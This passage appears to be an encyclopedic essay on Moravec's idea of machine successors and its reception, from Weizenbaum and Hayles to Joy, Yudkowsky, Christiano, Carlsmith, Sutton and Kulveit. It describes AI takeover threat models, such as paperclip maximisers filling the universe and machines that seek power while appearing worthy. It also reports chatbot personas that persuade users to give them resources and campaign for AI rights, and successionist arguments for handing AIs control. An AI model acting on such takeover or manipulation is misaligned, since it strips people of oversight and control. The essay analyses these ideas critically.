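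Resurrection is also separate from the other reasons, because it does not require humans to give way to machines. Machines under human control could gather the same clues and rebuild the dead while the living kept Earth. They would have fewer resources, but by Moravec's own figures, a tiny part of the solar system would have plenty of room for human minds.

### If the machines did not inherit our values

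Most of Moravec's case depends on the machines caring about at least some of what people care about. If they cared about none of it, their descent from us would be no reason to welcome them, since a virus that escapes from a laboratory may also have been made by people. Their survival after a comet strike would be no comfort to us, and the dead would be brought back only if the machines were curious about them. The argument that this future is inevitable would be unaffected, but it never showed that the outcome was good.

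The claim about more interesting minds would still be partly persuasive. Someone who values intelligence or discovery wherever it occurs could welcome a universe full of brilliant machines that had no interest in humanity. But discovery and good stories are themselves human values, and the machines' lives would be better than ours only if they inherited enough from us to care about these things, or at least enjoy them.

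Some AI researchers did value intelligence in this way. Weizenbaum recalled a seminar about 20 years earlier with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asked which side the participants would take if the interests of human beings conflicted with those of intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum said he was the only one who voted for humanity.

### Weizenbaum's comparison with *Mein Kampf*

Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 to Jewish parents, and his family fled Nazi Germany for the United States in 1936. He became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. According to Platt, he considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

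Weizenbaum set out his objections in a lecture at Klagenfurt, Austria, on 1 February 1990. The lecture's German title means "Artificial Intelligence as the Final Solution of the Human Question", an allusion to the Nazis' name for the murder of Europe's Jews. He read out a passage in which Moravec wrote that humans would fade away like aged parents and that very little would be lost. Moravec also wrote that we could be proud when the machines called themselves our descendants, and Weizenbaum remarked that we would no longer be there to be proud.

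Weizenbaum did not believe that anyone could build such machines, but he thought this hardly mattered. He had read 20 to 25 reviews of the book, and complained that they missed the point by asking whether its predictions were feasible. He wanted to know why intelligent and probably likeable people were enthusiastic about the disappearance of humanity, and why society paid for their research. He feared that such ideas would make nuclear war seem less terrible, since humanity was going to disappear anyway.

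In an interview published the same month, he explained the comparison with *Mein Kampf*. He said that people in the 1920s had thought Hitler's ideas too absurd to take seriously, and that people were now treating Moravec's ideas the same way. He did not want to tell publishers what they could print, but he was astonished that Harvard University Press had issued *Mind Children* without comment, as just another scientific book.

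This part of the comparison concerns how people received the two books, and it could apply to any alarming idea that they ignored. Weizenbaum later gave Pörksen a reason based on what Moravec wrote. Nazi propaganda had helped make mass murder seem acceptable by describing Jews as vermin, and Weizenbaum thought that describing people as mere information-processing machines could similarly destroy respect for human beings. He granted that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror, but he saw in both Nazism and Moravec's writing a fantasy of a perfect new man.

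The comparison is unfair to Moravec in important respects. The Nazis ranked groups of people and murdered those they despised. Moravec proposed no violence, wanted to give everyone a pension, and valued individual minds so highly that he hoped to save them all from death. A nuclear war would also have destroyed the civilisation that he expected to build the machines, so his argument gave no reason to be indifferent to such a war.

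But some of Weizenbaum's criticism does not depend on the Nazi comparison. He told Pörksen that nobody should measure human dignity by what a machine can or cannot do. Moravec measured humanity in almost exactly this way by advising humans to bow out "when we can no longer contribute", since people stop contributing when machines do everything better. He never applied this standard to individuals, and the pension he proposed would support people who contributed nothing from birth. He did not explain why a standard that would be cruel to apply to one person should be right for the whole species.

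Weizenbaum also suggested that the men who dominated AI research envied women's ability to bear children. Platt raised a similar possibility with Moravec, who was infertile after cancer treatment. Moravec answered that his obsession with robots had begun long before his illness. Even if Weizenbaum was right about the motive, that would not show Moravec's conclusion was false.

### The body and human values

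The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles began *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her reaction to Moravec's idea, in *Mind Children*, of downloading a mind. His dream struck her as a nightmare, and she wondered how someone so intelligent could believe that the mind could be separated from the body. Even if it could, she doubted that it would stay the same in an entirely different medium. Her book examines how scientists came to think of information as something that could move between materials unchanged. She objected that information always exists in some physical form, and that the form matters.

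Weizenbaum had used a hand on someone's shoulder to illustrate the importance of the body. In his conversation with Pörksen, he imagined a young man who has quarrelled with his girlfriend and feels a hand on his shoulder in the library, and then a wanted criminal who feels one in a railway station. In the Klagenfurt lecture, he said that one must first have a shoulder to have the experiences that give the touch its meaning. This is too strict, because people can understand many experiences they have never had. But they do so by comparing them with their own, and a mind without a body would have much less to compare them with.

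Moravec agreed with his critics more than they acknowledged. He expected robots to learn to see and move before they could reason, and he thought an uploaded human would need a simulated body to stay sane. But he expected competition to make uploaded people give up the simulation, and he expected Exes to turn their limbs into computing elements. If human values grew out of bodies that tire, feel pain and need other people, then machines could store everything humans wrote about kindness or grief and still have no use for either. Hayles's objection therefore casts doubt on his claim that machines would inherit human values, even if intelligent machines are possible.

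The critic Mark Dery objected to the wish to escape human limits. According to RealTime's *Countering cyber desire*, his book *Escape Velocity* attacked the utopian hopes that writers such as Moravec placed in robots and migration into space. Dery called the wider movement "a theology of the ejector seat".

### Reviewers who welcomed the vision

Many reviewers enjoyed the books. *The Guardian*, as quoted on the bookseller Fishpond's page, called *Mind Children* "an intellectual party that shouldn't be pooped", however much it disturbed the neighbours. Rasmus praised the same book as "a mental preparation" for the integration of people and technology. Weizenbaum had feared it because he too saw it as a preparation.

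*Robot* met with similar enthusiasm. Dewdney quoted the advice to bow out and did not object to it. His main worry was that Moravec's regulations might be authoritarian. Case was most impressed by the warning that robots would leave the great majority of workers unemployable, and he did not ask whether people should let robots inherit the earth. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge told Platt that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of other technological optimists, and quickly added that he meant this as praise.

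Killheffer had expected to feel the same way. Rationally, he agreed with Moravec in principle, but part of him strongly resisted. When he wrote his review, he was still unsure whether this resistance was only sentimentality. He leaned towards the view that "no species should accept extinction without a fight". This is more a statement of loyalty than an argument, though Moravec's readiness to side with the machines was also a form of loyalty.

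Moravec noted in the manuscript that Easton reviewed that a few critics had called his earlier book "horrific", a "nightmare" or "immoral". His last chapter answered nine objections to machine intelligence, in the form that the mathematician Alan Turing had used in a 1950 paper. One was that thinking machines could not be possible because the consequences would be too dreadful. That objection is easy to answer, because dreadful things do happen. Weizenbaum had made a different objection, that the machines were impossible and that it was dreadful to want them.

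## How later writers on AI risk reread the vision

Weizenbaum condemned Moravec's future but believed that nobody could build it. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that it was possible. In his *Wired* essay of April 2000, he quotes *Robot* at length and treats it as a warning. Some of the most important later essays on AI risk do not mention Moravec. They also describe machines that outgrow humanity and spread through space, but differ from his account of what those machines would want.

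### Joy's use of *Robot*

Joy traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. The passage that troubled him most describes people who never decide to give machines power but come to rely on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. He turned the page and learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, which resembles the account of slow loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

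Joy then found *Robot* and tried its passages on his friends. The longest he prints is the comparison with South American marsupials that Moravec used in his case for pensions. Joy includes the passage's hopeful ending, in which taxes support people, but still calls it a "textbook dystopia". He then cites the laws meant to keep robot industries "nice", and Moravec's remark that a human could be seriously dangerous "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". Moravec thought good laws could contain these dangers for a time, but Joy wants to avoid a future in which people need such laws to stay alive.

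Joy concluded that, in Moravec's view, "humans clearly face extinction". This is accurate about biological humans but omits Moravec's hope that people could survive as patterns inside the machines. Joy rejects that hope elsewhere in the essay because he expects a downloaded existence to be so unlike a human one that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He presents this as likely but does not explain which human qualities would be lost or why.

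The marsupials are a weaker precedent than either man suggested. About a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, and one has spread north into Canada. Competition between species often ends with one species confined to fewer places, much as Moravec's humans keep only Earth. But opossums survived because they could find food their rivals left. Moravec expected robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space in general, which would leave humans no such refuge unless the law provided one.

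Joy based much of his argument on his experience as a programmer. He had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable and said they were "not nearly there yet". Moravec's plan would require people to build laws into machines far more capable than any Joy had worked on, and to get the laws right before the machines grew too powerful to correct. Joy also stressed the danger of self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a machine that copied itself every month could become about a thousand machines in ten months and a million in twenty.

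Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which is almost what Moravec had told Platt. This did not reassure Joy, who thought great danger could build up through small advances that each made sense on their own.

Joy considered moving people into space, but he asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, and suspected that the danger would follow the emigrants. Moravec instead wanted to keep people on Earth and send the dangerous minds away. Joy also thought that defensive shields could be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to guard against. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", or limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

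Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, followed by treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Joy insisted on verification, but he admitted that it would be harder for robotics because companies would develop the technology for ordinary commercial uses. Some recent proposals for AI would limit something easier to measure, such as the total computation a developer uses to train one neural network.

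Muehlhauser and Helm, in a chapter on machine ethics, cite Joy's essay alongside works by Bostrom and others for the claim that a much more powerful AI could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. Joy wrote more about competition, accidents and misuse than about goals. He did not discuss the bubble of Mind, so he left open whether the things that machines built across the universe would be worth anything.

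### Yudkowsky's case that the bubble could be worthless

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answers an imagined critic who pictures a galactic civilisation of agents quite unlike people and thinks it bigoted to bind the future to human prejudices. Yudkowsky says that as a child he read the same science fiction as such critics, and that he once believed it. The essay does not mention Moravec.

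Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange successors that did not look or live like humans, even if he could not share their pleasures or understand their life stories. But he thinks such a future is possible only with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". By metamorals he means, roughly, the standards that people use when they revise their morals. Without this inheritance, he expects a future so dull that nobody would mourn its loss.

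His argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence makes a mind better at achieving its goals but does not choose the goals. A mind can understand what people value and have no wish to produce it.
2. Human values came from a particular evolutionary history, so they will not appear automatically in a mind with a different origin.
3. A powerful machine uses resources for whatever it values. Anything else survives only if the machine finds it useful or has no reason to remove it.
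4. Some human values depend on one another, so leaving out even one of them can make the others nearly worthless.
5. A machine that lacks such a value, and that nobody can stop, will therefore fill the universe with things of almost no worth.

The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have the same reasons as an Ex to seek matter, energy and intelligence, because all of them help it make paperclips. It would design excellent probes, turn asteroids into computers, and expand at nearly the speed of light. An astronomer in another galaxy might be unable to tell its expanding front from the bubble of Mind. Once it had no problems left to solve, it would turn the computers into paperclips too. Humans made the machine, and it may have read everything they ever wrote, but neither fact gives it a reason to keep a simulated Earth running.

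Such a machine, however intelligent, would have no reason to reject its goal as silly, because its only standard for judging goals is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal would be a mistake, since a machine with a different goal would make fewer of them.

A much smaller omission could do almost as much damage. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values except boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying one ideal experience. Any intelligent agent has some reason to explore, since it may find something better, but this reason can run out. Suppose a mind has a thousand possible activities, each giving a fixed amount of satisfaction. If it tries each one once and then repeats the best a billion times, only about a millionth of its life will be new to it. Yudkowsky thinks the human desire for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of our evolution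 that most possible minds would not share.

Moravec was tired of the human soap opera and hoped that greater minds would have better stories. A serious problem for this hope is that a machine might not have inherited the capacity for boredom, so it could repeat a single scene forever and see nothing wrong.

Yudkowsky also describes a mind that always has the pleasant feeling of having made a great discovery or helped a friend, but never does either. Another of his machines makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, much as in the society without consciousness that Bostrom feared. But Bostrom worried that competition would remove value from minds that started with it, while Yudkowsky's machines lack part of it from the start and would produce a bad future even without rivals.

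### How small errors can ruin a future

Much of the argument depends on the claim that one missing value can ruin the rest. Yudkowsky accepts that some losses would be less serious. He also says that a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, so the essay illustrates the claim more than it proves it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later gave a more careful version in *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024). He defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation, which means pursuing a goal as far as one's power allows.

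A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine divides all its resources between happiness and discovery, in shares x and y, so that x + y = 1. Suppose also that people think neither is worth anything without the other, and value the result at √(xy). The best division is half and half, which gives a value of 0.5. The table shows what three machines with slightly or greatly different goals would do.

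| What the machine maximises | Share for happiness | Share for discovery | Value to people | Proportion of the best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51x + 0.49y | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| x^0.6 × y^0.4 | 60% | 40% | 0.49 | 98% |
| x^0.9 × y^0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.30 | 60% |

The machine in the first row gives happiness and discovery almost the right weights, but it treats them as interchangeable. It therefore devotes all its resources to the one it slightly prefers and creates nothing that people value. The machine in the last row has badly distorted priorities but still pursues both, and it keeps more than half the value. The amount of value lost therefore depends heavily on the kind of mistake. If machines inherit the general structure of human values but get some of the proportions wrong, their future could still be quite good.

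The paperclip example also makes the machine's goal seem randomly chosen. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this as a stereotype. An unaligned AI is one that does not try to do what its makers want. Partly on the basis of a Twitter poll, the post suggests that the stereotype is a major reason many effective altruists expect such AIs to create very little value. The poll is weak evidence about why people hold that view, but the objection is reasonable. Today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, so their goals may be much closer to ours than a random mind's would be. Moravec similarly told Platt that the robots' goals would be imitations of ours.

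Learning from human writing makes a universe of paperclips less likely, but it does not guarantee that machines will inherit enough from humans. Human writing contains cruelty and propaganda as well as kindness, and a system has to model all of it to predict it well. Further training then encourages some behaviours over others, but developers can reward the wrong ones by mistake. Even a machine that behaves like a decent person in ordinary situations might not do so when it controls a galaxy, because it would have no human example to copy.

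### Which machines would make good successors?

In his essay, Yudkowsky sees little middle ground between a machine that inherits our values in detail and a future without worth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explored that middle ground in a 2018 essay, asking which unaligned AIs people could be glad to see take over the rest of the universe. He did not discuss Moravec, who had confidently answered much the same question.

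*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's remark that many people have a strong intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants. Christiano thought this intuition came from comparing AI to children, and that comparing AI to corporations would be just as accurate. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its own kind of profit, instead of the automated children that optimists imagine spreading through the universe and making their own kind of art. Something very close to this happens in Moravec's account, where many Exes begin as the research divisions of failed companies.

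Christiano also argued that even if a machine deserves moral concern, the universe would not necessarily be better if the machine got what it wanted. People who call machines their children can easily confuse the two issues. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a discussion of his essay, compares AIs to animals, which many people think deserve moral consideration because they can suffer. It is wrong to torture a tiger, but nobody concludes that tigers should run the world. Christiano worried that people who argued for the welfare of AIs would end up arguing for their right to rule. Developers might also make machines that were better than humans at seeming to deserve sympathy, and anyone who refused to give them power would look like a moral monster.

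Christiano counted a machine as a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If the aligned AI's future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth at least that much. He guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish would recover about 25 per cent of the value that people lose by failing to align them, but he was very unsure and thought that further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. At 25 per cent, an average unaligned AI would fall far below the standard, so people would need some way to recognise the good ones.

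Human extinction might also have some positive value, because other civilisations could eventually use the stars humanity left alone. A worthless bubble of machines expanding at nearly the speed of light would take those stars, so it could be worse than extinction.

Christiano argued that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, using a scheme he called implausible and "completely insane". People would simulate a planet until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then show its inhabitants the real world and hand it over to them. The new rulers would be aliens running on computers, but Christiano saw little reason to value their future less than ours, because they would have come from the same sort of process that produced humanity. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, each would give up its own world and get another from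 its simulators.

A selfish civilisation could cheat by accepting a new world and never giving one up. The simulators would therefore test each civilisation and release only those that would give a world to someone else. A civilisation deciding whether to take part could not be sure that it was not in such a test itself, so even a selfish one would have a reason to be generous. Moravec had wondered whether a simulated person might escape from a machine's thoughts. In Christiano's scheme, an entire civilisation could leave its simulation by showing that it is kind. One drawback is that the simulators would have to repeat much of evolution, including the suffering of countless animals, unless they found a way to leave the suffering out.

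Christiano still preferred to build an aligned AI, because people would then have longer to think about what sort of universe they wanted and could still choose a successor later. If they gave control to an unaligned machine first, they would probably be unable to change their minds. He considered a good successor a possible second choice if alignment turned out to be too difficult.

### Carlsmith on mistrust and control

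Anyone who believes that only detailed human values can make the future good has a strong reason to want to control it. Carlsmith examined this idea in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Carlsmith summed up the series in a lecture at Stanford University on 1 October 2024.

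The first essay opens with what Carlsmith calls the "second species" argument. Its only premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He says this logic is very far from airtight, but he likes the intuition behind it, which he also expresses as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." The argument is close to Moravec's use of the marsupials, but Carlsmith is more open about how little such an analogy can prove.

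In the series, Carlsmith uses the term "deep atheism" for a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. A deep atheist does not expect evolution or a superior mind to produce good results unless someone with good values directs it. Moravec trusted both more. He was willing to let competition choose among the Exes, and he expected superintelligent foresight to prevent most of their wars.

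Carlsmith warns that deep atheism can lead people to seek extreme control over the universe. In Yudkowsky's account, both humans and the machines they fear have this ambition. Carlsmith writes that people who care whether the future has value seem to face "a need to exert more control. More yang." Yang is the active, forceful principle in Chinese philosophy. This conclusion makes him uneasy because there are good historical reasons to fear anyone who seeks so much power.

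If slightly different values lead to very different universes, as the fragility argument holds, this may be true even when both sets of values are human. A universe designed entirely around one woman's ideals might seem nearly worthless to her neighbour. Someone who fully accepts the argument might therefore fear an all-powerful stranger almost as much as an all-powerful machine. It would also not be enough for an Ex to have once been human. It would need the right human values, and people disagree about what those are.

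People already live with such disagreements, partly by following rules that leave others free to pursue different goals. Carlsmith argues that tolerance and respect for boundaries should matter in dealings with AIs too. Suppose a thousand parties with different values compete for a billion galaxies, and each has an equal chance of winning them all. Each party would get a million galaxies on average, the same as if they divided the galaxies equally. But a party that mainly wanted a safe home would much prefer the equal division, because the contest would give it a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with nothing.

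But such an agreement needs enforcement, because a paperclip-making machine would honor it only while the others could punish violations. Tolerance can reduce the number of values that humans and machines must share, but the machines would still need a lasting reason to leave people alone after people had lost the power to resist them.

### The case for succession today

Moravec's conclusion still has influential defenders. In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for putting humans ahead of possible digital successors. The most prominent academic defender is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He received the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a 2023 discussion in Toronto that it may one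 day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons. He said that humanity has no government or shared point of view that could direct the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop when machines reach the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton counted augmented humans among the possible successors, so his argument does not necessarily imply a world without people.

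This argument depends less than Moravec's on each new machine finding customers. But countries can agree on limits without sharing a government or a point of view, as they did for the weapons that Joy discussed. Intelligence and power are also only loosely linked among humans, since the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent. The link may be tighter when the difference in intelligence is much larger, as it is between humans and chimpanzees.

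Sutton also thinks succession would be good. In 2025, BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reported his claim that building intelligent machines, which can then produce their own designs, is part of humanity's purpose. He had earlier estimated a 25% chance of something like AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, the date Moravec gave for machines as intelligent as people.

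In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) presented AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. He asked people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that the result would be an "unalloyed good", though he expected creating superintelligent agents to take several decades. But the next step in a natural process need not be good or a reason for pride. For example, the Sun will eventually evaporate Earth's oceans as part of its normal development.

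His political argument is better. In the 2026 talk, Sutton compared the politics of AI to the politics of people and said that both should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. People can trade with one another and live under the same laws without sharing all their goals. Governments that tried to force everyone to share goals have often become tyrannies. An authority powerful enough to control every AI could therefore be dangerous itself, which is also why Moravec wanted antitrust clauses.

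Cooperation works among humans partly because they need one another and have roughly similar abilities. Neither would be true of humans and superintelligent machines. Moravec had already imagined a decentralised society in which Exes trade and value a good reputation, but that society still absorbs newcomers who have nothing to offer. Sutton's argument is a good reason to distrust a single controller, but it doesn't show that humans would be safe without one.

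The writer Daniel Faggella thinks humanity should give way only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He looks in particular for consciousness and a continuing ability to develop new powers and forms of value. He is more demanding than Moravec, because an unconscious machine that only made paperclips would fail his test, however powerful it was.

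Faggella cares little whether humans remain in charge. In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he describes a successor "above man as man is above rodents". The comparison should worry people, since humans poison rats and experiment on them. It is also unclear how anyone would confirm that a machine was a worthy successor. People can check whether it proves theorems, but they have no accepted test for consciousness, and a machine that sought power would have a reason to appear worthy.

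### Kulveit's explanation of why the idea spreads

Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers successionist views false and dangerous, but his main aim in the essay is to explain why they might spread whether or not they are true. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic argument that they may lose control of it, and most also want to think of themselves as good. It is also painful to think that machines will make human achievements irrelevant. Kulveit argues that people can relieve this tension by believing that AI replacing humanity is heroic, desirable or inevitable. He expects the temptation to be strongest among those closest to AGI development.

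Unlike Yudkowsky and Christiano, Kulveit names Moravec. He quotes the sentence from the synopsis of *Robot* in which Moravec calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form", alongside Sutton's remark about children: "We guide them, teach them, but ultimately, they grow into their own beings". Sutton says AI will be no different. The similarity fits Kulveit's view that new ideologies reuse old ideas, though it does not show that Sutton took the comparison from Moravec.

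Moravec's own beliefs are hard to explain as relief for a guilty conscience. He had wanted thinking machines since childhood, and he was already writing about turning the universe into mind in 1978, when nobody was close to building an AGI. But Kulveit is trying to explain why an idea spreads, and people may later have found comfort in this one for reasons quite different from Moravec's.

Some of his other examples fit less well. He quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says that humans will always be the masters of technology and so does not expect machines to inherit the world. A better example is Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous promoter of the effective accelerationism movement. Jezos claims that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. He shares Moravec's enthusiasm for transforming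 matter, but a measure based on energy doesn't account for minds or their welfare. Hardly anyone would say that a forest fire improves a forest, though it releases energy much faster than the living forest did.

Explaining why people believe something also cannot show that they are wrong. Successionists could reply that their opponents are moved by fear of death and loyalty to their own species. Kulveit largely sets aside whether successionist claims are true in his main text and gives his counterarguments in an appendix.

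Successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, which Christiano would accept. They then rely on the much bolder claim that the succession we are likely to get, if we do nothing to prevent it, will be good. Moravec argues in a similar way. He defends succession by describing children who share our values, but the heirs he predicts include orphaned company divisions that have survived a long contest for matter.

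Kulveit also warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He says some ChatGPT 4o personas already persuade people to give them resources, form emotional attachments and campaign for AI rights. Chatbots that claim to be conscious can spread by winning people's protection, while companies have reasons to make their assistants deny consciousness and seem content to serve. Moravec would have built such contentment into his machines. Whether a machine claims or denies consciousness, its statements about itself may reflect what helps it spread or sell, so they are poor evidence of whether it suffers or deserves to rule.

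Kulveit allows that a future version of humanity might choose to hand over control, but he thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and as a society. Waiting would put some stars out of reach, which matters to someone who wants minds to fill the universe, but the loss would be tiny. A signal sent today could cover 16 billion light years. Each year of delay reduces that distance by about one light year, and the reachable volume by about one part in five billion. A thousand years of reflection would reduce the volume by about one part in five million.

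Delay would be much worse for people alive now. About 60 million people die each year, and anyone who agrees with Moravec that uploading could save them has a strong reason to hurry. But this is a reason to develop uploading or better medicine quickly, which people could do without giving machines control of the universe.
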